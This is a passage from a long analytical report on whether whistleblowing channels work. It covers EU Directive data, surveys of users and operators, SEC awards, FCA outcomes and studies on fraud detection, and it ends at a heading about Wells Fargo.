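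Ireland's police ombudsman told the network that an anonymous disclosure had led to a prosecution and conviction. This example shows that anonymous information can sometimes support a criminal case, which some other authorities doubt.

### Writing back to anonymous reporters

Anonymous reports often lack a detail that an investigator needs, such as the date of a delivery or the number of a machine. If the authority cannot ask the reporter for it, it may have to close the case. Many authorities therefore use software that gives the reporter a secure mailbox, where the reporter can read and answer the authority's questions without revealing a name or address.

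Of the 23 authorities that answered this part of the survey, 11 had such a tool, 6 had a partial solution and 6 had neither. Most of those with a tool used GlobaLeaks, a free open-source program. NEIWA concluded that most anonymous reports to authorities without such a tool did not lead to investigations, and that authorities with a tool or even a partial solution investigated a much larger share.

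Only nine authorities, however, could say what share of their anonymous reports led to an investigation. Most of the others accept these reports without knowing what happens to them. Nine authorities are too few to isolate the effect of having a mailbox. Those with one may also have more staff or stronger powers, and either could explain why they investigate more. NEIWA now recommends that its members collect the missing figure.

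The German office started using GlobaLeaks on 1 July 2024. Before then, anonymous reporters could receive questions only if they had set up a separate email address. The anonymous share of reports rose from 40% in the second half of 2023 to 71% in the second half of 2024. Kölbel doubts that the new tool caused most of this increase, because the form barely changed and few people think about later correspondence when they choose to be anonymous.

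In the sampled cases where handlers noted why they had contacted the reporter, 91% of the contacts were at least partly to get more information. But many reporters never log in again. Some think their part is over once they have sent the report, and others become afraid when they realise someone might identify them. The Externe Meldestelle des Bundes calls this a major challenge because it often can't pass a report on without an answer.

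Suppose an authority can use 40% of anonymous reports as they arrive, and could use half of the rest if the reporters answered a few questions through a mailbox. If 31% of reporters return to the mailbox, the rate among NAVEX's customers, the usable share rises to about 49%. If 80% return, it rises to 64%. The authority would gain more from persuading people to return than from buying better software. It could, for instance, tell them before they send the form that it will probably have questions and when to check for them.

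Anonymity need not be a great handicap once a report has arrived. Kölbel found no statistically significant link in his sample between anonymity and whether the office closed a report or passed it on. In the American experiment, by contrast, audit committee members were less willing to spend money on anonymous allegations. German staff may be more used to them, since most of the reports they receive are anonymous. They also have less to decide, because passing a report on costs the office little, while investigating one can cost a company a great deal.

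### What the Commission has to work with

The Commission would need results from every country to judge whether external channels are working. But under Article 27(2), Member States need only submit statistics they hold centrally, and their answers to the Commission's standard questionnaire have not been comparable. In evidence to the Commission, NEIWA (2026) wrote that many Member States supply incomplete data, which do not reliably show the rules' effect.

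The German and Austrian figures suggest that a total of national figures would have no clear meaning, and that ranking countries by them would be worse. The Commission asks the German office to report only cases in which the law covered the reporter, so the number sent to Brussels is smaller than the 1,802 reports counted in 2024. The German figures also include the two specialist authorities for financial markets and competition. Austria counts every message to the bureau, including those to the ministry's internal channel.

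The word "follow-up" has a similar problem. In the comments that accompany the evidence, members of the network complain that the Directive's definition covers almost anything an authority does after receiving a report. Counts of follow-up would be more meaningful under the members' proposal, which would require whoever receives a report to review it and, if it proves right, propose a remedy. The organisation would then have to carry out that remedy unless it had substantial reasons not to.

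The Directive's scope also affects what the Commission can learn. NEIWA points out that it doesn't cover breaches of the rules on workers' health, safety and working conditions. German lawmakers chose to include offences in this field, which then became the largest specific category of reports. Many of the people who reported these dangers in Germany would have no right to protection in a country that adopted only the Directive's minimum. NEIWA also asks for explicit coverage of corruption, because some organisations have ignored reports about it on the grounds that it falls outside the Directive.

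So far the Commission has mainly examined how countries wrote the Directive into their laws, and it adopted a report on this in July 2024. According to NEIWA, the Commission found that half of the Member States had not correctly transposed a rule on when whistleblowers can face criminal charges over how they obtained their information, for instance by secretly recording a conversation. That rule may well matter to a frightened employee, but a review of legal texts can't show whether anyone acts on reports.

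The Commission's wider evaluation, which is meant to address how the Directive works in practice, was still under way in April 2026. The network's evidence is useful because its members handle reports every day, but they also have an interest in the outcome, since they are asking for clearer roles, stronger powers and independent supervisory authorities. Their criticism of the data is more persuasive than most claims from interested parties because it also reflects badly on their own record-keeping. Transparency International's *Whistleblowing Authorities in Europe*, which comes from outside the network, also lists inadequate data collection among the weaknesses of national systems, along with limited resources and poor coordination between authorities.

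NEIWA wants the Directive to require every external channel to collect and publish standardised data. That would help, but if the present categories stayed the same, the Commission would only get 27 sets of figures on investigations and penalties. In Germany, the authorities that receive the reports would also have to tell the office whether they found the danger and whether anyone removed it. Otherwise, the statistics could fail to distinguish a report that led an inspector to clear a blocked fire exit from one that an inspector never opened.

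## What users and operators say, and how experts rate the laws

Official records don't always show what became of a report. In 2025 and 2026, several groups instead asked people who use reporting channels, run them or study the laws behind them. Their accounts range from almost complete failure to considerable success, depending largely on who was asked.

### Forty organisations and a lot of uncertainty

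The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society groups at EU level, ran an online questionnaire from January to March 2026 for the Commission's evaluation of the Directive. Forty organisations in Denmark, France, Italy, Latvia and Romania completed it. Thirteen were public authorities, ten were civil society organisations, seven represented workers, four represented businesses or employers, and six were other types of organisation. The Committee chose which organisations to approach, so the answers don't represent whole countries.

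One question was whether whistleblower reports in the respondent's country regularly lead to investigations, disciplinary measures or corrective action. Nineteen organisations said yes, four said no and 17 were unsure. The yes answers make up 83% if the unsure group is left out but fewer than half of all 40, so the result could be used to defend or criticise the Directive. Neither figure measures how often reports succeed. The question also combined investigating with correcting, so an authority that opens many investigations but corrects nothing could truthfully answer yes.

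Inexperience explains only some of the uncertainty. Of the 40 organisations, 26 had worked on whistleblowing cases since their country adopted the Directive's rules. At least three of those 26 must have been unsure, even if all the other 14 were too.

The answers therefore suggest that results are hard to see, even for organisations that deal with whistleblowing professionally. Confidentiality hides good results as well as bad ones, so this doesn't mean the results are poor. Germany's federal reporting office often doesn't know how its own cases ended, so outsiders are unlikely to know either.

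Five of the eight Italian respondents said that reports regularly lead to action, as did four of seven in Latvia, five of nine in France and five of twelve in Denmark. None of the four Romanian respondents did, although respondents there also said that reports to external channels had nearly doubled in 2024. Four organisations are a very small sample, but their answers show how reporting can rise without visible results. All nine French respondents said that authorities and courts lacked the resources to enforce protection, yet most of them thought that reports led to action. Both can be true because an authority can correct a problem and leave the reporter to fight a dismissal alone.

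Twenty-four respondents thought potential whistleblowers saw external channels as trustworthy to a large or moderate extent, compared with 18 for internal channels. Since public authorities were the largest group of respondents, some may have been rating channels that they or their colleagues run.

Fifteen organisations knew of the reporting tools that EU institutions had set up, but none had used them. Individuals usually make reports, and a Danish ministry or an employers' association would seldom need to, so this is limited evidence that the tools go unused. It's more worrying that the other 25 organisations either didn't know about the tools or weren't sure, and a worker such as a meat packer is even less likely to have heard of them.

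### Sixteen whistleblowers and the Luxembourg exception

VoiceGuard, an EU-funded project on whistleblower protection, published a much more negative *Needs Analysis* in March 2026. Its researchers interviewed 16 whistleblowers: five from Luxembourg, four from the Czech Republic, two each from Bulgaria, Greece and Spain, and one from Romania. They also held group discussions with 32 professionals, including lawyers, judges, psychologists and compliance officers.

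Most of the whistleblowers said they had received no acknowledgement or heard nothing about what happened next, a pattern VoiceGuard calls a "black hole". Half had used more than one channel, often because the first had failed. One lost access to email and other work systems, which made it harder to document the wrongdoing. Another obtained recordings of superiors discussing how to "crush" them.

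Professionals in several countries described the protection systems as "compliance theater", meaning they exist on paper but don't work in practice. This is close to what organisational researchers call decoupling. The professionals pointed out that organisations often appoint managers to receive reports, so a complaint about a plant manager may go to someone who depends on him. One said that an organisation tried to find out who had made a report before looking at its contents.

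The Luxembourg whistleblowers were far more positive. VoiceGuard gives their answers as percentages, but they come from a questionnaire that only 12 to 14 people answered. The percentages correspond to these counts:

| Whistleblower's answer | Luxembourg | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation handled the report professionally | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |
| The report led to concrete changes | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
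| I felt protected from retaliation | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |

*Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* (Nowers, 2026) repeats two of the Luxembourg percentages without the counts. It compares them with "five other member states", but VoiceGuard's text refers to four.

If VoiceGuard had drawn these 13 people at random from a single population, a difference as large as the one on concrete changes would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, so small numbers alone are unlikely to explain the gap. But VoiceGuard found them through its partners' professional networks, civil society organisations and legal clinics, and each partner may have known different kinds of cases.

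The Luxembourg whistleblowers also differed from the others in ways that had little to do with their country. All five used internal channels, whereas those in Bulgaria and Spain, and most in the Czech Republic, went to an authority or the public because they distrusted internal channels. Most cases in the sample came from the public sector, but Luxembourg was one of three countries that supplied most of those from companies and non-profit organisations. The differences in the table may therefore reflect the type of employer, or whether people trusted their employer before they reported.

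VoiceGuard concludes that Luxembourg proves effective protection is achievable, and blames failures elsewhere on "local cultural resistance". Five cases can show that an internal report can lead to change, but they provide very little evidence about national culture. The researchers also couldn't assemble a discussion group in Luxembourg, so they had no local professionals' views to compare with the whistleblowers' accounts. VoiceGuard's *Skills Assessment Report* (2026) later concluded that the organisations it covered in the same six countries lacked the "operational maturity" needed to protect whistleblowers.

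By VoiceGuard's count, seven people saw concrete changes, and the only four people who felt protected were among them. VoiceGuard calls this a strong statistical association, but three of the four were from Luxembourg, so it may only reflect the same gap.

### How companies judge their own channels

Companies are much more satisfied. EQS Group's *4 in 10 companies exposed to misconduct in their organization* (2025) reports a survey of 2,200 companies in five European Union and neighbouring countries, the United Kingdom and the United States. EQS, which sells whistleblowing software, ran the survey with the University of Applied Sciences of the Grisons in Switzerland.

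Of these companies, 63% had an internal channel for employees. Companies considered 61% of the reports they received, from employees and outsiders together, to be relevant and substantial, though this does not necessarily mean the reports were substantiated. They classed 10% as abusive, meaning the sender intended to damage someone's reputation. This share was the same whether or not people could report anonymously, which is evidence against the common fear that anonymity invites malicious reports. But the companies themselves decided which reports were abusive, and an accurate accusation can easily look malicious to the manager it names.

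The most impressive result is that 49% of companies said their channels had uncovered more than two-thirds of their total losses from misconduct. EQS doesn't make clear whether this figure covers all companies or only those that had experienced misconduct. A bigger problem is that companies can count only the losses they know about.

A company that has discovered €300,000 in fraud losses, €210,000 of it through its hotline, will report that the hotline uncovered 70%. If the finance director has also taken €2 million that nobody has noticed, the true share is about 9%. The company's answer would be honest, but answers like it are most misleading where the hotline missed the most serious fraud.

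Christian Hauser, the professor who led the project, called the results "clear evidence of the preventive effect" of these channels, but uncovering a loss is different from preventing one. He also said that companies with established systems limit financial damage better, but this may be because they are better managed. Better management could also explain Stubben and Welch's finding about busy hotlines and lawsuits.

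Some employers are less enthusiastic. Compliance's *Whistleblowing Report 2025* (2025), an article in a German trade magazine, notes that a study of mid-sized German businesses evidently reached a less favourable conclusion, though that study wasn't representative.

Company size may be part of the reason. The University of Applied Sciences of the Grisons' *Whistleblowing Report 2018* (2018), based on 364 Swiss companies, found that large companies received an average of 54 reports a year, while small and medium-sized companies received one every three years. If reports arrive at random at that rate, a smaller company has about a 72% chance of receiving none in a given year, so its owner can pay for a channel and get no reports even if every employee knows about it and trusts it.

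### Why a good law can leave a channel idle

*Raising the Floor* (2026) rates the laws meant to make these channels work. The Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that represents whistleblowers and campaigns for stronger laws, prepared the rating with the Whistleblowing International Network, an association of similar groups. They compared the laws of all 27 Member States with 20 standards of good practice. The average score was 14.2 out of 20, and countries scored from 10 to 18.

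The laws' compliance was highest, at 94%, for defining who is protected. It was 89% for duties to acknowledge reports, follow up on them and give feedback, but only 50% for full compensation after retaliation, so a whistleblower can win in court and still end up worse off.

The lowest result, about 15%, was for "duty speech", or disclosures that people make as part of their normal work. Suppose a hygiene inspector at the meat plant writes in her weekly report that colleagues are changing dates. Most Member States would protect her only if she used a prescribed reporting channel. This gap could matter a great deal for warnings of danger, since inspectors, engineers and auditors find and record hazards as part of their jobs.

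A high score is weak evidence that people use a channel or that anyone acts on the reports it receives. Only two of the 20 standards deal directly with channels and follow-up, so a law could fail both and still score 18, the highest score any country achieved. Even if a law with full marks requires follow-up, the authority may have too few investigators to do it. The rating also gives credit for a legal duty to inform the public, but some employees may still not hear of the channel and so won't use it.

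Users' and professionals' answers also sometimes differ from the state of the law. Three of the four Romanian organisations that answered the European Economic and Social Committee said that their national law protected whistleblowers effectively, but none could confirm that reports regularly led to action. Luxembourg had VoiceGuard's best results, yet Nowers recounts that it was among the countries the EU's Court of Justice fined for adopting their laws late.

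The Government Accountability Project also warns that mandatory channels could make matters worse. An internal report might warn a corrupt organisation of the evidence against it, giving it time to hide that evidence and discredit the reporter before any authority gets involved.

In the Transparency International report *How Effective is Whistleblower Protection in the EU?*, Rebegea and Terracol (2026) also looked at how the laws work in practice. According to Nowers's summary, they found that few formally recognised whistleblowing reports were being processed, and suggested that people knew too little about the law, that authorities interpreted it narrowly and that advice was hard to get. The low number of reports is the most direct sign of idle channels in the legal assessments. But a narrow interpretation can also make a busy channel look idle, because an authority may act on a report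 without classing it as whistleblowing.

Penalties for breaking the rules ranged from €15 to €1 million, and authorities rarely imposed them. The European Commission took several governments to court for adopting their laws late, but the EU Whistleblowing Monitor reports no enforcement action so far over gaps in the laws themselves.

### Aggrieved reporters, satisfied operators and legal experts

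VoiceGuard acknowledges that people with bad or unresolved experiences were more likely to take part in its interviews. This could make failures seem much more common than they are. Suppose organisations handle 700 of 1,000 reports well and 300 badly. If 1% of the satisfied reporters and 10% of the dissatisfied ones agree to an interview, researchers will interview seven satisfied reporters and 30 dissatisfied ones. About 81% of the interviews will then describe a failure, although only 30% of the reports were handled badly.

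Reporters also see only part of what happens. They know whether anyone wrote back, so VoiceGuard's "black hole" is fairly good evidence that recipients neglected their duty to give feedback, but weaker evidence that they did nothing about the problem. The packer may hear nothing for months while inspectors remove the old meat from the plant.

Companies know more about how their investigations ended, but they have a stake in believing they handled them well. EQS also benefits from favourable results because they help it sell software. Neither companies nor VoiceGuard's whistleblowers can describe the dangers that somebody saw and never reported.

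Legal experts rely less on memory, and anyone who doubts their reading of a law can check the text. But many of them work for organisations that support whistleblowers and campaign for reform, so they mostly meet people whose cases went wrong. Nowers presents the VoiceGuard, Government Accountability Project and Transparency International reports as reaching the same verdict in three different ways. But the last two are not independent, because the Whistleblowing International Network helped to produce both and many of the same national experts worked on them. Nowers also contributed to the Transparency International report and reviewed the Irish assessment for the Government Accountability Project report.

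Testimony is stronger evidence when it contradicts what the witness or the interviewer would be expected to say. VoiceGuard looked for gaps in protection and recruited people partly through groups that help whistleblowers in trouble, yet all five Luxembourg whistleblowers said their reports had led to concrete changes. That is better evidence for the warning hypothesis than praise from far more companies for their own hotlines, although researchers would still need to check what changed and whether it removed a danger.

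## Enforcement outcomes of American and British reporting programmes

Financial regulators in the United States and Britain can investigate reports themselves and penalise companies, unlike Germany's federal reporting office. The American regulator also pays for useful information. Formal channels should work well under these conditions, and their results include fines, prison sentences and changes in companies' accounts.

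### How the SEC pays for tips

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the SEC to reward people whose information leads to a successful case. Anyone can send a tip, including investors and outside analysts, so the programme is not only for insiders.

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out who qualifies for an award. A person must give the SEC original information, drawn from their own knowledge or analysis, before the SEC or certain other bodies ask for it. The information must lead to an enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million. The award is 10% to 30% of the money collected, and several people may share it.

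Suppose an accountant's tip leads to $20 million in sanctions, of which the SEC collects $15 million. Her award would be 10% to 30% of the amount collected, or $1.5 million to $4.5 million. Because the maximum is below $5 million, the rules presume that she gets the full 30%, unless she took part in the wrongdoing, waited unreasonably long to report it or interfered with her employer's internal channel. The SEC can still pay her less if she gave little help. If the company has no money to pay the sanctions, she gets nothing.

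Because the SEC awards whistleblowers a percentage of the sanctions, they could be tempted to wait while a fraud grows. To discourage this, the SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay, which it did eight times in fiscal year 2025. When several people claim a share, it also gives weight to who came forward first. Employees don't have to report internally first, but doing so can increase their award.

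The table combines the 2025 report with three other sources. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) gives the 2024 awards, and Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* breaks down that year's tips. Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) gives the 2026 figures and the enforcement totals, which cover all SEC cases, including those where no whistleblower helped.

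| Fiscal year, ending in September | Tips | People awarded | Total awards | Enforcement actions | Money ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 25,000 | 47 | Over $255 million | 583 | $8.2 billion |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | 48 | Over $60 million | 456 | $17.9 billion |
| 2026 | About 26,000 | 65 | Over $158 million | 348 | $1.1 billion |

Some of these awards were for real warnings. In 2025, for example, one whistleblower received about $2 million for information that prompted the SEC to open an investigation and helped stop an ongoing investment fraud.

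### Why awards divided by tips is not a success rate

The SEC gave awards to 48 people in 2025 and received 27,000 tips that year. The two numbers are barely related, so their ratio of less than 0.2% doesn't show that the SEC ignores almost everyone who reports.

Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips, after sending about 14,000 the year before. Tips from everyone else rose from about 11,000 to 15,000, or by more than a third, while the total rose by only 8%. The total may become even harder to interpret, because lawyers for whistleblowers say artificial intelligence is producing a surge of tips (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*).

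The awards are also for tips received earlier, usually by years, because the SEC must first investigate, win or settle the case, invite claims and rule on them. In 2026 it granted more than twice as much in awards as in 2025, although it brought 24% fewer enforcement actions and ordered 94% less money to be paid. Rising awards can therefore make the programme look healthy while the SEC is bringing fewer of the cases that would lead to future awards.

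A useful tip can earn the whistleblower nothing. One whistleblower in the 2025 report explained complicated transactions to SEC staff, identified witnesses and documents, and saved the staff a lot of time. The SEC paid no award because it had collected no money by the time it ruled on the claim. A tip also earns nothing if it leads to a $900,000 penalty, or if it prompts a company to fix the problem before the SEC brings a case.

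Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 tips arrive in one year and 60 of them eventually lead to a correction or a penalty. In 20 cases the company corrects the problem without a penalty, in 20 the penalty is too small for an award, in 10 the SEC collects nothing, and in 10 it pays the whistleblower. The award rate is 1%, although 6% of the tips led to a correction or a penalty.

The SEC's decisions on award claims are no better a measure of how often tips succeed. It denied awards to 275 people in 2025, nearly six times as many as it paid. But people can claim an award in a case they contributed nothing to, and the SEC barred five claimants from the programme that year for repeated claims of this kind. To calculate the success rate of tips, the SEC would have to follow each year's tips to their conclusion, as Kölbel did with the German reports. Its 2025 report doesn't include the number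 of tips that led to an investigation.

### Penalties in cases with a whistleblower

In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) asked whether whistleblowers had made a difference in completed cases. They examined all the cases that the SEC and the Justice Department had brought over misleading financial statements since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and compared those in which an employee had blown the whistle with those in which none had.

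They identified many of the whistleblowers through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. OSHA also handles complaints from employees who say their company punished them for reporting financial misconduct, and it must pass their allegations on to the SEC. The researchers obtained 934 such allegations from 2002 to 2010.

Cases with whistleblowers ended in higher penalties for companies and employees and longer prison sentences for executives. Regulators also started proceedings sooner. The earlier start matters more for a warning system than the heavier punishment, since it may shorten the time in which investors lose money.

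The often-quoted dollar figures come from an earlier draft with a different sample. That draft, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015), covered 1,133 cases from 1978 to 2012, 145 of which involved a whistleblower. Penalties in those 145 cases averaged $77 million more for companies and $39 million more for employees, and prison sentences were about 22 months longer. Enforcement also took about ten months longer, perhaps because investigators had more evidence to examine. This is consistent with the 2018 finding, because proceedings can start earlier and still last longer.

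The draft also attributed $16.86 billion in extra penalties to whistleblowers. That figure is the sum of the two average differences, multiplied by 145, so it is only as reliable as those averages.

The main weakness of comparing penalties in cases with and without whistleblowers is that agencies choose which allegations to pursue. Suppose the SEC receives 100 allegations from employees and pursues the ten with the best documents. It has less choice about whether to pursue a company that publicly admits its accounts were wrong. The whistleblower cases would then bring larger penalties even if investigators could have obtained the same documents by subpoena. Employees may also be more willing to risk their jobs over a large fraud than a small one.

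In the draft, Call and colleagues controlled for many differences between cases, including how long the misconduct lasted, how far the share price fell when it became public and how many senior executives the agencies accused. They still found a large effect after also reweighting the cases to make the two groups more alike. But these adjustments can't account for how strong the investigators' evidence was when they decided to proceed.

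The study also leaves out allegations that led to no enforcement action. If the SEC ignored 95 of 100 sound warnings and acted vigorously on the other five, its whistleblower cases could still look excellent. The OSHA allegations date from before the SEC began paying rewards, so the results don't show whether the reward programme works, which Call and colleagues said they weren't trying to evaluate. The results are decent evidence that investigators do better with an insider's help, but they don't show how often investigators listen to insiders who offer it.

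### Whether reports and rewards deter fraud

A channel can also prevent fraud that enforcement statistics would never have recorded. In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde 2017), Wilde, one of Call's co-authors, compared companies that an employee had reported with similar companies that had faced no such allegation. The reported companies afterwards misstated their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively, and the improvement lasted at least two years beyond the year of the allegation. In Newswise's *Whistleblowers make a difference*, Wilde attributes this to complaints alerting managers that regulators may start looking at them more closely.

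Some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Employees are most likely to complain when a company's accounting is unusually bad, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more normal one. The comparison companies correct for this only if their accounting had been equally bad beforehand. POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* points out that Wilde could observe only whistleblowers who had filed a retaliation claim with OSHA. Companies that listened to an employee and did not retaliate are therefore missing, and they may have improved more or had less to improve.

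A reward programme might also deter fraud at companies that nobody has reported. This is hard to measure because Dodd-Frank applied to almost all listed American companies at once, leaving no obvious comparison group. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) uses differences in state law to form one. Some states already paid whistleblowers who exposed fraud against the state, which could include accounting fraud at companies in which the state's pension fund had invested. Dodd-Frank should therefore have changed less for those companies than for others.

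The method compares newly exposed companies with companies that state laws already covered, before and after the SEC programme began in 2011. Suppose the estimated chance of fraud fell from 5% to 4% in the first group and from 5% to 4.8% in the second. The programme's estimated effect would be the difference between the two falls, 0.8 percentage points, or 16% of the original risk. Berger and Lee's actual estimates range from 12% to 22%, depending on the statistical model.

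Nobody can observe undetected fraud, so the study used the F-score, which estimates the probability of manipulation from figures in a company's accounts. Relying on this score is the study's biggest weakness, because managers might have learned to keep their accounts looking normal, which would lower the score while the fraud continued. The two groups of companies may also have recovered differently from the financial crisis, which overlapped with the 2008–2010 comparison period. On the other hand, if Dodd-Frank also deterred fraud at companies that state laws already covered, the method would understate the law's effect.

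Other researchers had estimated that about 112 of every 1,000 large listed companies were committing fraud. A 17% reduction, the middle of Berger and Lee's range, would prevent fraud at about 19 of them and leave it at 93. That would be a considerable achievement for one programme, though Berger and Lee did not assess its costs.

The result can't be attributed to the money alone, since the same law introduced both the rewards and a new office to receive tips. But Berger and Lee found that the state laws reduced the probability of fraud by 11.5%, and by more where whistleblowers stood to earn more, which suggests that the money matters. Lee had estimated the reduction at 7% in an earlier dissertation, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

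### What the British regulator counts as action

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of nearly 35,000 British businesses, doesn't pay for reports. But it publishes a breakdown of what happened to every report it closed, which the SEC's annual report lacks. The FCA's *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) counts 1,375 new reports in the year to March 2026, up 22%, and 1,252 closed ones.

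| FCA category | What it covers | Reports closed |
|---|---|---|
| Significant action to manage harm | Enforcement, a compulsory review by an outside expert, or restrictions on a firm or individual | 59 (5%) |
| Action to reduce harm | Visits, requests for information, or a firm's formal assurance that it follows the rules | 464 (37%) |
| Report informed our work | Useful background, but no direct action on this report | 662 (53%) |
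| Recorded for future reference only | No sign of harm | 43 (3%) |
| Other | Duplicates, very vague reports, or matters outside the FCA's remit | 24 (2%) |

The FCA took strong action on 5% of reports, took at least some action on 42%, and found some use for 95%. It highlights the 42% figure, most of which is "action to reduce harm", a category that includes merely asking a firm for information. Such a request would count whether it uncovered a fraud or cleared the firm. None of the categories records whether the report was right or whether the firm fixed the problem.

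The outcome "informed our work" is even harder to judge from outside, because a supervisor might use a report to decide which firm to inspect next, or read it once and forget it. The FCA says these reports helped it prevent harm, but gives no way to check this.

The 59 cases of significant action are better evidence for the warning hypothesis, because such measures cost a firm money or limit its business, and a regulator that only wanted to reassure people would have little reason to take them. The share of closed reports that led to significant action also seems to be growing. It rose from 3% in FCA's *Whistleblowing quarterly data 2025 Q4* to 9% in FCA's *Whistleblowing quarterly data 2026 Q1*, and then to 14% (56 of 395 reports) between April and June 2026.

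Chmiel (2026) notes in *FCA Takes Significant Action in 56 Whistleblowing Cases, Up Sevenfold* that the share of reports leading to any direct action had barely changed in a year, from 44% to 43%. The FCA was acting more forcefully, but on about the same proportion of reports. The reports may have become more serious, or the regulator tougher. Several employees may also have reported the same firm, as the table counts reports, not firms. The FCA doesn't link outcomes to allegations, so its data can't show how far each of these explains the change.

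People who report to the FCA have been much less satisfied than its figures suggest. In its 2022 survey, 15 of 21 respondents were dissatisfied with how it had handled their report, and almost 40% said they probably or definitely wouldn't report to it again, according to Akin's *The FCA Pledges to Improve Its Whistleblowing Framework* (2023). But Slaughter and May's *Financial Regulation Weekly Bulletin* (2026) notes that the FCA had asked only 68 of 1,041 whistleblowers, and dissatisfied people may have been more likely to respond.

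Criticism of the FCA's treatment of whistleblowers continued in October 2026, when a cross-party parliamentary group called for an independent investigation after the death of the whistleblower Simon Andriesz. The FCA instead asked a newly appointed non-executive director on its own board to review its dealings with Andriesz, with help from outside lawyers. According to Akin's *UK Whistleblowing Update* (2026), the final report should appear in spring 2027. Cases like this may discourage people who hear about them from reporting problems.

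### Programmes without rewards or clear offences

The SEC pays awards as a share of the sanctions, so its scheme can't easily be copied where no law forbids the danger. A government could instead pay a fixed sum for each confirmed danger, with more for earlier warnings, but somebody would have to decide what counts as a danger without a court judgment or a fine to go by. Britain's current plans avoid this difficulty because the government is consulting on rewards for people who report to the Serious Fraud Office, which investigates and prosecutes crimes. A successful scheme there would therefore provide little evidence about dangers that are legal.

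The deterrence findings may not carry over either, because they concern deliberate fraud that can lead to prison. If no rule covers a dangerous machine, even a manager who knows about the danger may have little to lose from a report.

The FCA's methods look easier for other authorities to copy. It can order an outside expert to review a firm without first proving an offence, and it did so last year after reports that questioned the competence of a firm's leaders and its treatment of customers. Such reports involve judgment, as do many reports about danger. Another authority would need the legal power to demand a review and enough expertise to understand the findings.

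Publicity also increases tips without rewards. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators’ Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, studied OSHA's announcements about workplaces that had broken safety rules. OSHA used a cutoff to decide which violations to announce, so the researchers could separate the effect of the publicity from that of the violation. After an announcement, tips about nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15%. The increase was larger when OSHA mentioned its whistleblowing programme or when a whistleblower had exposed the original violation.

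A group of workplaces that usually produced 20 tips would then produce about three more. OSHA doesn't pay for these tips, so employees seem to respond to evidence that somebody acts on them. An authority with no clearly defined offences to enforce would have no violations to announce, but it could publish examples of dangers that companies removed after a report.

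## Known failures traced back to earlier reports

Investigators can also start from a public failure and work backwards to find out whether anyone had reported the problem through a reporting channel, when the report arrived and what the recipient did with it. Inquiries after a scandal often have access to emails and case files that hotline statistics leave out, so they can show at which of the six steps a warning stopped. They can also measure the time between the report and the exposure.

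### Who exposes large frauds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, identified who first exposed frauds at large American companies. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, then removed smaller companies, dismissed suits, settlements under $3 million and some other cases. That left 216 alleged frauds, nearly all of which the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

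For each case, they read about 800 news articles to find out who had triggered the exposure. This was sometimes not the person the press called the whistleblower. At Enron, for example, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the insider usually described as the whistleblower.

In 152 of the 216 cases, someone other than the company's own management or board exposed the fraud. Employees did so in 17% of these, more than any other group. The media and industry regulators each exposed 13%, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%. (A 2007 working paper by the same economists put the employees' share at 19%.)

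These figures show that insiders help expose fraud, but they are weak evidence about reporting channels. Dyck and colleagues count an employee who sued the company the same as one who wrote to a regulator. If a company ignored an employee's hotline call and a journalist exposed the fraud two years later, they credit the journalist. If the company listened and announced the problem itself, the case falls into a group they left out of most of their analysis.

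They also found that financial rewards encouraged employees to expose fraud. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for whistleblowers had no visible effect. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

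Dyck and colleagues point out that their data don't include frauds that nobody caught or frauds that companies caught so early that the public never heard of them. A good internal channel would mostly catch fraud that early, so the study can't measure how often such channels work.

### Tips and fraud against employers

Tips look more important in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body. The survey covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers. Tips uncovered 43% of them, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, which suggests that their tips uncovered just under a quarter of the frauds.

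For the survey, examiners certified by the association each described the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, provided that the investigation was complete and they were reasonably sure who had done it. The survey therefore excludes tips that companies ignored and tips that led to inconclusive investigations. The 43% is the share of solved frauds that began with a tip, so it doesn't measure how often a tip leads to a solved fraud.

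Many of these tips also bypassed formal channels. Among people who didn't use a hotline or similar mechanism, 32% reported first to their direct supervisor.

Frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with a formal reporting mechanism and 17 months at those without one, and the median losses were $100,000 and $150,000 respectively. Detecting fraud six months earlier is a useful gain if the mechanism caused it. But all 18 anti-fraud controls that ACFE examined, from surprise audits to codes of conduct, were associated with smaller losses and faster detection, so better management may explain the difference.

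The employer is the victim in all these cases. The owner of our meat plant would welcome a report that somebody was stealing the meat, but may be less happy to learn that his manager is changing the dates on it.

### Wells Fargo and its busy hotline

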